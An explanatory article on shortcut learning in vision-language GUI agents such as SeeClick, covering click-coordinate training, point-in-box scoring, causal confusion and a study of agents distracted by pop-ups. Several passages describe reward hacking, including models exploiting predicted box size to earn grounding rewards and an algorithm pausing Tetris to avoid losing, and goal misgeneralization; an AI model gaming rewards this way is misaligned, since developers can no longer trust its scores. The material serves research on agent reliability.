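# Shortcut learning in vision-language agents trained on GUI screenshots

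## How a screenshot agent learns where to click

A GUI agent takes a goal in ordinary language and a screenshot of a graphical user interface (GUI), and outputs an action such as a click or typed text. It is built on a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. Developers train these models to operate phones, websites and desktop programs largely on many examples that pair an instruction with the screen position it refers to. This training can lead to shortcut learning, in which the model learns a rule that predicts the right action in the training data but fails when the rule's cue no longer goes with the target. One such rule is "close buttons are in the top right corner", and researchers have reported that SeeClick, a screenshot agent from 2024, tends to click that corner.

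Many earlier agents worked from a page's HTML code or another text description of its controls. In *SeeClick*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) argued that such text is often unavailable for iPhone and desktop programs, and that even when available it is long and omits the layout and icons. An agent that works from pixels alone avoids those problems, but it has no list of buttons to choose from, so it must produce the click location itself. Researchers still test agents this way. For example, *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web, has a screenshot-only protocol.

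### From screenshot to coordinate

One of SeeClick's training examples pairs a phone screenshot with the instruction "View the new album of Jony J". The prompt puts this instruction inside a stock question about where to click, and the model has to learn to answer with the text "click (0.49, 0.40)".

A vision encoder cuts the screenshot into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, which the language model receives along with the words of the instruction. SeeClick works at a resolution of 448 by 448 pixels, which gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches at a common patch size of 14 by 14 pixels. A desktop screen 1,920 pixels wide has to shrink more than fourfold to fit, so a 16-pixel icon ends up less than four pixels wide.

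The agent outputs its answer as tokens, the word fragments and digits that a language model generates one after another. The answer's two numbers are normalised coordinates, which are fractions of the picture's width and height measured from the top left corner. On a phone screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels, (0.49, 0.40) is the point 529 pixels across and 960 down. On a screen of 720 by 1,600, it is 353 across and 640 down. A button can therefore have the same normalised coordinates on both phones even though its pixel coordinates differ. Rounding reduces precision. SeeClick writes two decimals, so neighbouring answers are about 19 pixels apart on a screen 1,920 pixels wide.

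In *From Pixels to UI Actions*, Shaw, Joshi and colleagues (2023) used another output format. They divided each axis of small test web pages into 32 bins and trained their model, Pix2Act, to output a bin. Some newer methods output no coordinates at all.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the correct string more probable. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y | s, x), where s is the screenshot, x the description of an element and y the text of its location. This loss does not account for how far a wrong coordinate is from the correct one, so probability placed on a neighbouring coordinate counts no better than probability placed on the far side of the screen. The loss also does not specify how the model should arrive at the coordinates. If close buttons in the training data nearly always sit in the top right, the model can lower the loss considerably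 by relying on the word "close" and ignoring the screenshot.

### Scoring a click

Grounding means finding the screen position of the element that an instruction refers to. The usual measure is point-in-box accuracy, the share of clicks that land inside the target's annotated rectangle.

Suppose the album in the example occupies a rectangle from 0.40 to 0.58 across and from 0.36 to 0.44 down. A click at (0.49, 0.40) is a hit, while one at (0.49, 0.46) misses by 0.02, or 48 pixels on the taller phone. A click at (0.95, 0.05), near the top right corner, also misses. One hit in three clicks gives an accuracy of 33.3%. Both misses count the same, although the first looks like poor aim and the second like a guess.

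Cheng and colleagues built a benchmark for this measure, ScreenSpot, with more than 600 screenshots and 1,200 instructions from phones, desktops and websites. They also measured how far SeeClick's clicks fell from the centre of the target, and most of the wrong ones were close to it. This suggests that poor aim is the main source of error on ordinary screens, but it doesn't show why the other clicks were correct. When a close button is in its usual corner, an agent that located it gets the same score as one that always clicks there. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OS-ATLAS*, found annotation errors in about 11% of ScreenSpot's items and released a corrected version.

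### GUI pre-training and the case of SeeClick

In GUI pre-training, developers train a vision-language model on screenshots, element descriptions or instructions, and element coordinates before training it on whole tasks. General models had mostly learned to locate things in natural images, whereas screens are dense with text and small icons. Shaw and colleagues had earlier used a related method that didn't include coordinates. They started Pix2Act, which has 282 million parameters, from a model that had learned to reconstruct simplified HTML from partly masked screenshots. Pix2Act scored 66.5 out of 100 on MiniWob++, a collection of small web tasks, compared with 17.1 without this pre-training.

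Cheng and colleagues built SeeClick on Qwen-VL, an open model from Alibaba with 9.6 billion parameters. They call the base model only Qwen-VL in the main text and result tables, but in the appendix on training settings they specify Qwen-VL-Chat, the version that Alibaba had already tuned for dialogue. Qwen-VL-Chat is therefore the correct baseline for before-and-after comparisons with SeeClick.

The web data came from about 300,000 pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. From each page's HTML, the researchers extracted elements with visible text or a "title" attribute (the label that appears when the mouse rests on an element), along with their positions. For phones, they reversed an existing dataset of captions for buttons and other controls, using each caption as the instruction and its control as the target. Nobody had to mark the web targets by hand, which makes the method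 cheap, but it also means that the target positions in the web training data reflect web designers' layout habits.

| The model receives, with the screenshot | The model must write | Web examples | Mobile examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of an element | Its centre point | 271,000 | 274,000 |
| Description of an element | Its rectangle | 54,000 | 56,000 |
| Centre point | Description of the element | 54,000 | 42,000 |
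| Rectangle | Description of the element | 54,000 | none |
| No element in particular | Summary of the screen | none | 48,000 |

Another 145,000 examples of general image questions and conversations, meant to preserve the model's other abilities, brought the total to about a million. In roughly two thirds of these examples, the model is given a description and must predict a location. Training took about a day on eight A100 GPUs.

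On ScreenSpot, point-in-box accuracy rose from 5.2% for Qwen-VL to 53.4% for SeeClick. SeeClick hit text targets more often than icons and widgets, with 78.0% versus 52.0% on phones and 72.2% versus 30.0% on desktops.

To find out whether better grounding helps with whole tasks, Cheng and colleagues gave SeeClick and Qwen-VL the same further training on recorded tasks. SeeClick still did better, scoring 67.0% against Qwen-VL's 48.4% on 35 MiniWob tasks, and 59.3 against 54.3 on Android in the Wild (AITW), a collection of recorded phone sessions. On Mind2Web, a set of recordings from 137 real websites, SeeClick got 25.5% of the steps right on new tasks, against 13.3% for Qwen-VL.

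The MiniWob results by task are more informative than the average. Some tasks keep every element in the same place during training and testing, so a model can succeed by memorising positions, while others rearrange the page each time. On click-color, which has a fixed layout, Qwen-VL succeeded 96% of the time and SeeClick 100%. On unicode-test, where the layout changes, the rates were 54% and 98%. GUI pre-training therefore helped a great deal on a task where memorised positions were not enough, which counts against the idea that it teaches only positions. However, the fixed-layout task left almost no room for improvement, so this comparison is more an illustration than a test. SeeClick did worse than Qwen-VL on some other tasks, with the success rate falling from 100% to 10% on find-word and from 100% to 68% on identify-shape.

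### Recorded tasks, then rewards

A user's goal seldom names the next button, so a model that can find an element from its description must still learn which action to take. In the second stage, developers fine-tune the model on recorded tasks. At each step, SeeClick receives the goal, the current screenshot and up to four previous actions, and learns to reproduce the recorded action. That action may be a click, typed text, a swipe or a statement that the task is complete.

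An agent can score well by memorising its training recordings if the test closely resembles them. Cheng and colleagues pointed out that test instructions in the original AITW split also appeared in training, with an average of about twenty similar recordings per instruction. SeeClick scored 76.2 on that split and 59.3 on a new one that kept the test instructions out of training. Part of the gap may come from the new split's smaller training set, because it kept only one recording per instruction.

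*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes another weakness of imitation in terms of the error rate per step. If a model errs with probability ε at each of H steps, the expected number of mistakes grows as Hε. But a wrong click can lead to a screen that no recording contains, where further errors are more likely, and in the worst case the expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε. This is one reason many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and an algorithm makes the rewarded ones more probable.

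For grounding, the reward is often the point-in-box check, which gives 1 if the click lands in the target's rectangle and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and gives each an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight clicks land in the rectangle, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two hits get an advantage of about +1.73 and the six misses about −0.58. If all eight land or all eight miss, the group provides no training signal. Developers can train on stored screenshots (offline) or let the agent act in live software (online), where it often gets a reward only if the whole task succeeds.

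Reinforcement learning can work with few examples. Hu and colleagues cite GUI-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers used about 3,000. But a reward for clicking inside the target's rectangle has the same flaw as the accuracy score, because the model gets the same credit whether it found the target or clicked there out of habit.

### Larger corpora

Wu and colleagues scaled up the first stage for OS-Atlas, which they built in two sizes on open models of 4 and 7 billion parameters. Their corpus holds more than 2.3 million screenshots and 13 million elements. Most of it is still web data, but programs also explored Windows, macOS, Linux and Android by acting at random or searching systematically. These programs read the positions of elements from the accessibility tree, the description of on-screen controls that operating systems provide for tools such as screen readers.

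Earlier collections, including SeeClick's, had drawn mainly on the upper part of each web page. Wu and colleagues rendered whole pages and cut them into screens of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, discarded pages whose elements were badly distributed (all clustered at the bottom, for example), and kept at most ten elements per page. They gave diversity and data quality as their reasons. A wider spread of positions should also weaken any link between a kind of element and one spot on the screen, though we can't conclude from these measures alone that it did. In the second stage, they again fine-tuned the model on recorded tasks, using a shared vocabulary of actions in which "tap" on a phone and "click" on a desktop were the same action.

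By 2026, the source of training data had shifted from single screens to video. In *Video2GUI*, Xiong, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the titles and descriptions of 500 million YouTube videos to select 4.16 million software tutorials, then used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to extract the instructions, actions and click positions. The resulting dataset, WildGUI, contains 12.7 million recorded task sequences and 124.5 million screenshots. Pre-training on it covers three tasks: grounding, predicting the next action from one screenshot, and predicting actions over a whole sequence. In a manual check of 200 actions, over 95% had accurate parameters, including click positions.

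On ScreenSpot-Pro, a grounding benchmark of high-resolution professional software, pre-training on WildGUI helped Mimo-VL-7B only when a later round of training on curated data followed it. The model scored 41.2% at the start and 28.2% after WildGUI alone. The later round alone raised the score to 49.3%, and the two together raised it to 56.9%, so WildGUI accounts for roughly half of the combined gain.

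### Computer use in late 2026

SeeClick is a poor guide to what the best agents can do now, as are most of the open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that researchers have used to study shortcuts. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) cites a score of 83.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of short desktop tasks. Of the paper's own 108 longer workflows, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, the same model completed 20.6%, with a partial score of 54.8%. The paper attributes the failures to forgotten constraints and skipped checks rather than to basic control of the interface.

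OpenAI has since reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 for GPT-6 Astra. According to Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, this is a partial score on a subset of the tasks, so it is not comparable with the 20.6%. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

Agents still misplace clicks at this level. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scored agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals within about 300 tasks. Claude Opus 5 reached 75.7%, and the evaluation found click-based mistakes, among other failures, across various models.

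## What counts as a shortcut

An agent's misplaced click counts as a shortcut only if it comes from a habit learned in training, rather than from poor aim or a distraction on the screen. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real-world use. One of its examples is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to rely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

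### Rules that pass the usual test

In their simplest example, they trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always in the top right or bottom left and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and location. It had learned where each shape appears, and nothing in the training pictures indicated that it should use shape instead.

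Geirhos and colleagues place shortcuts between overfitted rules and the intended rule. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new examples from the same source. A shortcut works on both but fails on out-of-distribution examples, which differ systematically from the training data. The intended rule works on all of them. A network trained to tell stars from moons could pass a test on new examples from the same source by using shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), so you can't tell from a high score which rule it uses.

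People decide which rule is intended. This is usually easy for a GUI agent, since a user who asks it to close a window wants the window closed wherever the close button is.

A larger dataset doesn't solve the problem if the same regularity appears throughout. If designers nearly always put close buttons in one corner, a corpus of 13 million elements will contain that regularity, just as a corpus of a thousand would.

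### Causal confusion

Fine-tuning on recorded tasks is a form of behavioural cloning, in which a model learns to predict an expert's action from what the expert saw. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) pointed out that such a model can mistake something that merely accompanies the action for its cause. In their example, a car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model that sees the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on. It predicts braking very well on recordings of a human driver, but on the road the light stays off until the model brakes. A model that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the road, and drives better.

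De Haan and colleagues added a small symbol for the previous action to the screens of Atari games. In Pong, the model given the symbol predicted held-out expert actions better than the model without it, but scored lower when it played. They also cite earlier results from a driving simulation that compared models with and without the car's past positions. The model with the history had a lower prediction error (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989) but about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

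GUI agents such as SeeClick, which receive their previous actions along with the screenshot, may make the same mistake. If the recordings often contain several swipes in a row, an agent can correctly predict many of those swipes by repeating its previous action, without using the screenshot. This is an inference from the games and simulations, which did not include GUI agents.

De Haan and colleagues propose testing whether a cue is a cause by intervening on it. They set the cue by hand and see whether the expert would act differently. For example, switching on the brake light does not make a human driver brake. If nothing changes the cue in this way, mistaking it for a cause can be harmless. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee in a kitchen where the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may infer the cup's position from the bowl's, which causes no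 problems as long as the two stay together.

### The definition for clicks

When an instruction asks for a click, it names an element, the element has a position on the current screen, and the click should land there. If s is the screenshot, i the instruction and e(i, s) the element that the instruction names on that screen, the intended rule is:

click = position of e(i, s)

A shortcut replaces the right-hand side with something easier to compute:

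click = g(cue)

The cue may be the type of screen (such as a pop-up) or a word in the instruction (such as "close"), and g gives the position that usually goes with that cue. The model can learn either rule because the two agree on most training data.

A researcher can test for a shortcut directly in two ways. If the researcher moves the button and keeps the instruction, the click should move with the button. If the researcher keeps the screenshot and changes the instruction to name a different button, the click should move to that button. An agent that clicks the same spot as before in either test has not used the position of the named button.

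Researchers also use "shortcut" more narrowly. *Agent-ScanKit* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses "visual shortcut" for cases where an agent can choose its action from the current screen alone, and "action shortcut" for cases where it can do so from the instruction alone.

### A worked example

Suppose a training set has 100 pop-ups, and the close button is in the top right corner in 80 of them. A model that always clicks that corner gets 80% right. A model that finds the button 70% of the time, wherever it is, gets 70% right. Training therefore favours always clicking the corner, and the first model also scores higher on any test set with the same mix of pop-ups. On pop-ups where the button is never in that corner, the first model scores 0% and the second still scores 70%.

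If the detector signals when it has found nothing, the model could also combine the two by clicking the corner only in those cases. On the training pop-ups, this adds 80% of the remaining 30%, for a total of 94%.

| Rule | Training pop-ups | Button never in the top right |
|---|---|---|
| Always click the top right corner | 80% | 0% |
| Click where the detector finds the button | 70% | 70% |
| Use the detector, and click the corner if it finds nothing | 94% | 70% |

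The training data do not force the model into the shortcut, because the best of the three rules depends on what is on the screen. But the model has to learn the detector before it can use this rule, while it can learn the fixed click almost at once. Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy, the loss that SeeClick's training minimises, encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

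A model can rely on a cue even when the cue is less predictive than the intended feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right answer) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). The experiments used generated data in which the intended feature indicated the right class 90% of the time, and a shortcut feature was no more reliable but easier to extract, for instance because it was scaled up. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but networks with just one nonlinear layer tended to favour the easier feature. When that feature was easy enough to extract, networks preferred it even though it was less predictive.

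The same thing happened in ResNet-18, an image classifier, when the less predictive feature was the colour of a larger object. So in the pop-up example, raising the detector's accuracy from 70% to 90% might not be enough to displace the fixed click. These were small classifiers, though, and the size of the effect may differ in a pretrained vision-language model with billions of parameters.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. The agent learned the shortcut of going to that corner, and still went there when they later put the cheese elsewhere. They were somewhat surprised that the shortcut persisted even when the cheese's position had varied during training within a small region around the corner. It faded only once the region was quite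 large.

In another game, CoinRun, the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level, and agents learned to run there rather than to collect the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was also enough. The number of exceptions a model needs evidently depends on the task, so the 20 unusual pop-ups in the example might or might not be enough to prevent the habit.

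### Why the training loss matters

The loss influences what a model does when it can't tell two positions apart. Suppose the training targets are buttons 100 pixels wide, half centred at x = 650 and half at x = 950, and the model picks up nothing that distinguishes the two groups.

A model trained with squared error outputs a single number c, and its loss is the average of (650 − c)² and (950 − c)². This average is lowest at c = 800, where it is 22,500, although a click there hits neither button. At either 650 or 950 it is 45,000, because the model is exactly right half the time and 300 pixels off the other half. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) explains that using squared error amounts to assuming that the actions form a single bell curve. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) points out that when there are several separate groups of valid actions, the prediction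 moves to their mean, which typically belongs to none of them.

A model that outputs coordinates as tokens can do better. It minimises cross-entropy by giving "650" and "950" a probability of one half each and "800" almost none. It then outputs one of the two and hits the target half the time.

The difference between squared error and token prediction matters more for shortcuts when the split is uneven. If 80% of the buttons are at 950 and 20% are at 650, minimising squared error gives 890, just outside the more common button. Token prediction gives "950" a probability of 0.8, and a model that always writes its most probable answer will click there every time. A screenshot agent that ignores the button's position should therefore tend to click precisely on the usual spot, and researchers can look for this pattern.

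*Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, notes that predicting separate categories introduces rounding and can separate related dimensions. If one button is at (650, 700) and the other at (950, 100), a model that chose x and y independently could click (650, 100), where there is nothing. An agent that writes x first and then y can avoid this, because its choice of y can depend on x.

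The choice of loss affects the form of the error more than whether it occurs. De Haan and colleagues found causal confusion both in Pong, where the actions are discrete, and in Hopper, a simulated robot with continuous actions. Averaging does harm only when inputs that look the same to the model have different answers. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* found little of this in standard robotic simulation benchmarks, where ordinary regression remained competitive.

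### Errors that resemble shortcuts

A positional prior, meaning a learned expectation of where a kind of element lies, is often useful. In the worked example, falling back on the corner raised the score from 70% to 94% and cost nothing when the button was elsewhere. Hermann and colleagues allow for this in their measure. When two features are correlated, even the best possible classifier relies to some extent on the less reliable one, so they subtract that amount:

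shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

By this standard, an agent that clicks the corner because the button is too blurred to make out is making a reasonable guess, but one that clicks the corner when the button is clearly visible elsewhere is relying too much on position.

An imprecise click comes from a different fault, in which the agent may have identified the right element but written the wrong coordinates. *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback* (2025) argues that models may fail to learn a reliable link between the coordinates they write and positions on the screen. These misses should land near the target and move with it, whereas habitual clicks stay in the same place when the target moves.

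Some clicks scored as misses aren't errors. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, call a click correct if it has the same outcome as a click on the annotated target. They ran the clicks predicted by three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two working web applications. About one in five clicks outside the annotated rectangle had the intended outcome on Gitea, a site for hosting code, and about one in three did on the online shop Oscar. Often the page had two links to the same place and the model picked the one that wasn't annotated. On ScreenSpot-v2, the corrected version of ScreenSpot, the researchers judged a sample of rejected clicks from 11 models by eye and found 6.4% of them correct. A pop-up with both an X and a "No thanks" link can raise the same problem, so a click outside the rectangle around the X does not by itself show that the model used a shortcut.

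Distraction means that the agent acts on screen content unrelated to the user's goal. *Caution for the Environment* (2024) describes pop-ups that cover the screen and block the appropriate actions, and chat messages that draw attention to a wrong one. An agent that clicks "Claim now" on a discount pop-up is distracted because it has responded to the pop-up's content, while clicking an empty corner is a different error. A researcher can tell these errors apart by moving the "Claim now" button, since the distracted agent's click will move with it. The same pop-up can produce both errors in different agents, so a simple count of failed steps would mix them together.

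Memorisation is narrower than a shortcut. An agent that always clicks the top right corner will succeed on new screens that follow the usual layout, with the target in that corner, while an agent that has memorised a particular screen and its answer will fail on them. The two are hard to distinguish when the test repeats training material, as it does in the original split of Android in the Wild. Testing on new screens with the usual layout reveals memorisation but not the shortcut.

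Reward hacking occurs in reinforcement learning when a model earns reward without doing what the developers wanted. Geirhos and colleagues mention an algorithm that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. In GUI grounding, *GUI-G1* (2025) found that models can exploit the size of the predicted box to gain common rewards, which are based on hits or on the box's area. Hu and colleagues caution that models may still game rewards that a program can check, such as box matches.

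Geirhos and colleagues discuss reward hacking as a kind of shortcut, but it helps to distinguish the two because they need different fixes. The Tetris algorithm was already failing at the intended task during training, and a better reward would have exposed the failure. In the maze, the reward was correct throughout and the agent did reach the cheese in training, so the developers would have had to change where they put the cheese.

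### Four pop-ups

These distinctions suggest testing an agent on four versions of a screen. In three of them, its next step is to close a pop-up, and the close button is in its usual corner, has moved, or is hidden. The fourth has no pop-up. The table shows what three kinds of agent would do, assuming their detectors work reliably on a visible button.

| Screen | Locates the button, never guesses | Locates the button, guesses the corner if it finds none | Always clicks the corner |
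|---|---|---|---|
| Button in its usual corner | Clicks the corner | Clicks the corner | Clicks the corner |
| Button moved | Clicks the button | Clicks the button | Clicks the corner |
| Button hidden | Reports that it is missing, or tries another way | Clicks the corner | Clicks the corner |
| No pop-up | Continues with the task | Continues with the task | Clicks the corner |

When the button is in its usual corner, all three agents make the same click and receive the same score. This gives no reason to prefer one explanation over another, however many such pop-ups are tested. Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its success, but it would be just as wrong to conclude from these pop-ups that the agent uses a shortcut.

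Moving the pop-up's button gives the clearest evidence of a shortcut, because there is still one correct answer and an agent that always clicks the corner will miss it. A click in the old corner suggests that the agent relies on the button's usual position, while a click just beside the new position suggests poor aim. The rest of the pop-up should stay the same, or the agent may fail for another reason, such as an unfamiliar design.

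A test that hides the close button is harder to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues require a good out-of-distribution test to have a well-defined intended solution, and a pop-up with no visible close button may not have one if the agent has to click somewhere. Clicking the usual corner is then a sensible guess. It shows that the agent has a positional prior, but not that the agent would ignore a button it could see. The evidence is stronger if the agent clicks the corner even when it could report that the button is missing.

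If the agent clicks in the corner of the screen without a pop-up, this is a default click in the full sense, since neither the button nor the pop-up is present. If the agent carries on with its task instead, it may still have a shortcut that only a pop-up triggers, and the researcher has to go back to the pop-up with the moved button to find out.

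## Does GUI pre-training make agents more faithful?

*Caution for the Environment*, which reported SeeClick's corner clicks, tested whether agents are faithful, meaning that they keep acting on the user's goal when something unrelated on the screen suggests another action. It concluded that GUI pre-training "facilitates the agent's faithfulness but can also introduce shortcut knowledge". The claim about faithfulness rests mainly on how rarely SeeClick followed distractions, and the claim about shortcuts on two habits the researchers noticed in its clicks.

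### The simulated screens

The researchers made 1,198 screenshots in four scenarios. Each screenshot contains a distraction that GPT-4 wrote to imitate an ordinary ad, notice or message. Nobody in these scenarios is attacking the agent.

| Scenario | Screens | Distraction | Gold action | Distracted action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 662 | A box over the homepage of a web shop | Close the box with its cross or a button such as "No thanks" | Do what the box suggests |
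| Search | 250 | A fake result among real Google results | Click any real result | Click the fake result |
| Recommendation | 176 | An invented product among real ones | Click any real product | Click the invented product |
| Chat | 110 | Discord messages that explain how to do something else | Click the control that serves the goal | Follow the messages |

An action that matches no available element counts as invalid. The gold, distracted and invalid shares can add up to less than 100% because some clicks hit a real element that is neither gold nor distracted. About 55% of SeeClick's clicks on the chat screens did this.

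The study covers ten models from 2023 and 2024. Five are general models accessed through online services (GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GLM-4V and Qwen-VL-Plus), and three are open general models (Qwen-VL-Chat, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 and LLaVA-1.6). The other two, SeeClick and CogAgent, are specialist models with additional training on GUIs.

General models named the element to click, and their answer counted if its words overlapped enough with the name of an annotated element. Specialists such as SeeClick gave coordinates, which had to fall inside the element's rectangle. A general model could therefore get credit for answering "the cross mark" without locating the cross, which SeeClick had to do.

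The researchers also varied how much help they gave the models. With the direct prompt, a model received only the goal and the screenshot. With the chain-of-thought prompt, used only for the general models, it first listed the clickable elements it could see and then chose an action. The third condition made the task much like a multiple-choice question by giving the model a list of the available actions, without marking which were gold or distracted.

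### SeeClick's default clicks

In an appendix, the researchers describe many of SeeClick's errors. In these cases, it often clicked the very top right corner when an irrelevant pop-up appeared, and the search bar on search pages. They interpreted the corner clicks as failed attempts to close the pop-up, and concluded that SeeClick was inclined to stay faithful but predicted the wrong coordinates.

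### How often the specialists followed distractions

With the direct prompt, SeeClick had the lowest average distraction rate of the ten models, at 6.84%, and GPT-4o was next at 9.09%. CogAgent, the other specialist, followed distractions 16.83% of the time, more than Claude (14.28%) and four other models. According to the appendix, both specialists had much lower rates than the general models, but this is true only of SeeClick. The narrower claim in the main text is that specialists are more faithful than open general models. CogAgent did have a lower rate than Qwen-VL-Chat (21.15%) and MiniCPM (24.42%).

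LLaVA, the remaining open general model, scores too close to CogAgent to rank one above the other. The study's overview gives LLaVA an average of 16.28%, slightly better than CogAgent. Averaging the study's results for the four scenarios reverses the order, with 17.5% for LLaVA and 16.9% for CogAgent.

These averages give each scenario equal weight, although pop-ups make up more than half of the screens. On pop-ups alone, CogAgent followed the distraction 30.59% of the time, the second-highest rate, after GLM-4V's 59.08%. Additional training on GUIs therefore does not reliably lower the distraction rate.

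### Missed clicks

An agent can also have a low distraction rate because it rarely clicks on any option. On the pop-up screens, 91.19% of SeeClick's clicks were invalid (about 604 of 662), 6.64% were gold and 2.17% were distracted. SeeClick therefore chose an option in only about 58 clicks, and about a quarter of those followed the pop-up.

The action lists help here because they make it much easier to give a valid answer. The table shows the pop-up results for eight of the models, as percentages of gold, distracted and invalid actions.

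| Model | Screenshot only | With a list of available actions |
|---|---|---|
| SeeClick | 6.64 / 2.17 / 91.19 | 78.29 / 12.42 / 9.29 |
| CogAgent | 52.73 / 30.59 / 16.68 | 43.41 / 53.27 / 3.31 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.30 / 15.94 / 83.76 | 19.51 / 75.92 / 4.56 |
| MiniCPM | 14.62 / 27.94 / 57.46 | 52.02 / 47.67 / 0.30 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 1.78 / 22.40 / 75.82 | 15.28 / 72.41 / 12.31 |
| GPT-4V | 67.44 / 6.57 / 25.95 | 83.27 / 16.26 / 0.47 |
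| GPT-4o | 86.64 / 6.53 / 6.83 | 73.04 / 26.01 / 0.94 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.26 / 11.94 / 10.80 | 77.85 / 21.69 / 0.46 |

SeeClick's distraction rate rose almost sixfold once it had the list, so some distraction had previously been hidden among its misses. But its gold share rose much more. With lists, it had the lowest distraction rate of all ten models on pop-ups, and only GPT-4V chose the gold action more often. This is the best evidence in the study that SeeClick's errors come mainly from failing to locate the right action rather than from favoring a wrong one.

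SeeClick's advantage on pop-ups doesn't carry over to search pages. The list raised its distraction rate from 11.20% to 23.20%, the second highest of the ten models and slightly above Qwen-VL-Chat's 21.60%. If SeeClick were generally better at keeping to the user's goal, it should have done better on both kinds of screen, so it may have learned something specific to pop-ups.

On the recommendation pages, SeeClick made no invalid clicks even without a list, so its low distraction rate of 13.07% can't be due to misses. It was distracted on 23 of 176 screens, compared with 34 (19.32%) for Qwen-VL-Chat. That difference could easily be chance (treating the two results as independent samples, the gap of 6.25 percentage points has a standard error of about 3.9). An agent could also get a low rate on these pages while ignoring the goal. The invented product replaced a random real one, so an agent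 that always clicked the same spot in a grid of eight products would hit it only 12.5% of the time, and all its other clicks would count as gold.

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, measured intention and ability separately on 90 desktop tasks that agents should not simply carry out as instructed. An AI judge read each agent's reasoning and actions and recorded whether the agent intended the undesired action and whether it completed it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4.1 both intended it in 84.4% of tasks, but the smaller Qwen model completed it in only 21.1%, compared with 54.1% for GPT-4.1. Counting only completed actions would have made the Qwen model look much safer than it was. SeeClick outputs only coordinates, with no reasoning to read, so its intentions are harder to establish.

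### The comparison with Qwen-VL-Chat

Researchers would need an ablation to find out whether GUI pre-training caused SeeClick's behaviour. They would train the same base model with and without the GUI data, then test both versions the same way. *Caution for the Environment* does not include this experiment. The closest it comes is comparing SeeClick with its base model, Qwen-VL-Chat.

The four scenarios, each with and without action lists, allow eight comparisons between the two models. SeeClick had the lower distraction rate in seven (all except search with action lists) and the higher gold share in five. The researchers describe this as a consistent improvement for most scenarios, prompts and measures, and attribute it to the GUI training.

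The comparison has several weaknesses. Qwen-VL-Chat answered in words and SeeClick in coordinates, so their answers were scored differently, and the researchers gave SeeClick prompts in the format of its training data. The difference in scoring probably affects the share of invalid actions most. It can hardly explain the whole gap on pop-ups with lists, where Qwen-VL-Chat followed the distraction 75.92% of the time and SeeClick 12.42%. Something in SeeClick's training very likely changed which action it chose.

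It is less clear what in SeeClick's training might have made it more faithful. Its GUI pre-training examples contain no user goal that competes with a distraction, so they don't directly teach the model to choose between the two. Pre-training might help indirectly, for example by teaching the model what a close button is. If the researchers tested a version of SeeClick with further training on recorded tasks, that stage could also be responsible, since the recordings show people dealing with obstacles to their goals. CogAgent's results are evidence against a simple effect of GUI training, because its distraction rate on pop-ups rose to 53.27% when it had the list.

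### Is the corner click a shortcut?

The researchers say that SeeClick "often" clicked the top right corner, but they don't give a count. They blame these clicks for SeeClick's invalid actions, so the number of clicks could be anywhere from a few dozen to about 600. They also didn't test a pop-up whose close button had moved.

Some details do point to a shortcut. Search pages were also difficult for SeeClick, but there it tended to click the search bar rather than the corner. This fits a shortcut whose cue is the type of screen. Some pop-ups could also be closed with a text button such as "No thanks". In its developers' tests, SeeClick hit most text targets on desktop screens, so it should have been able to hit many of these buttons. Its gold share of 6.64% suggests that it seldom targeted them.

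But SeeClick's corner click may also have been a reasonable guess based only on where such crosses usually appear, since a small cross can be almost invisible at the model's low resolution. Enlarging the cross would help separate the two explanations.

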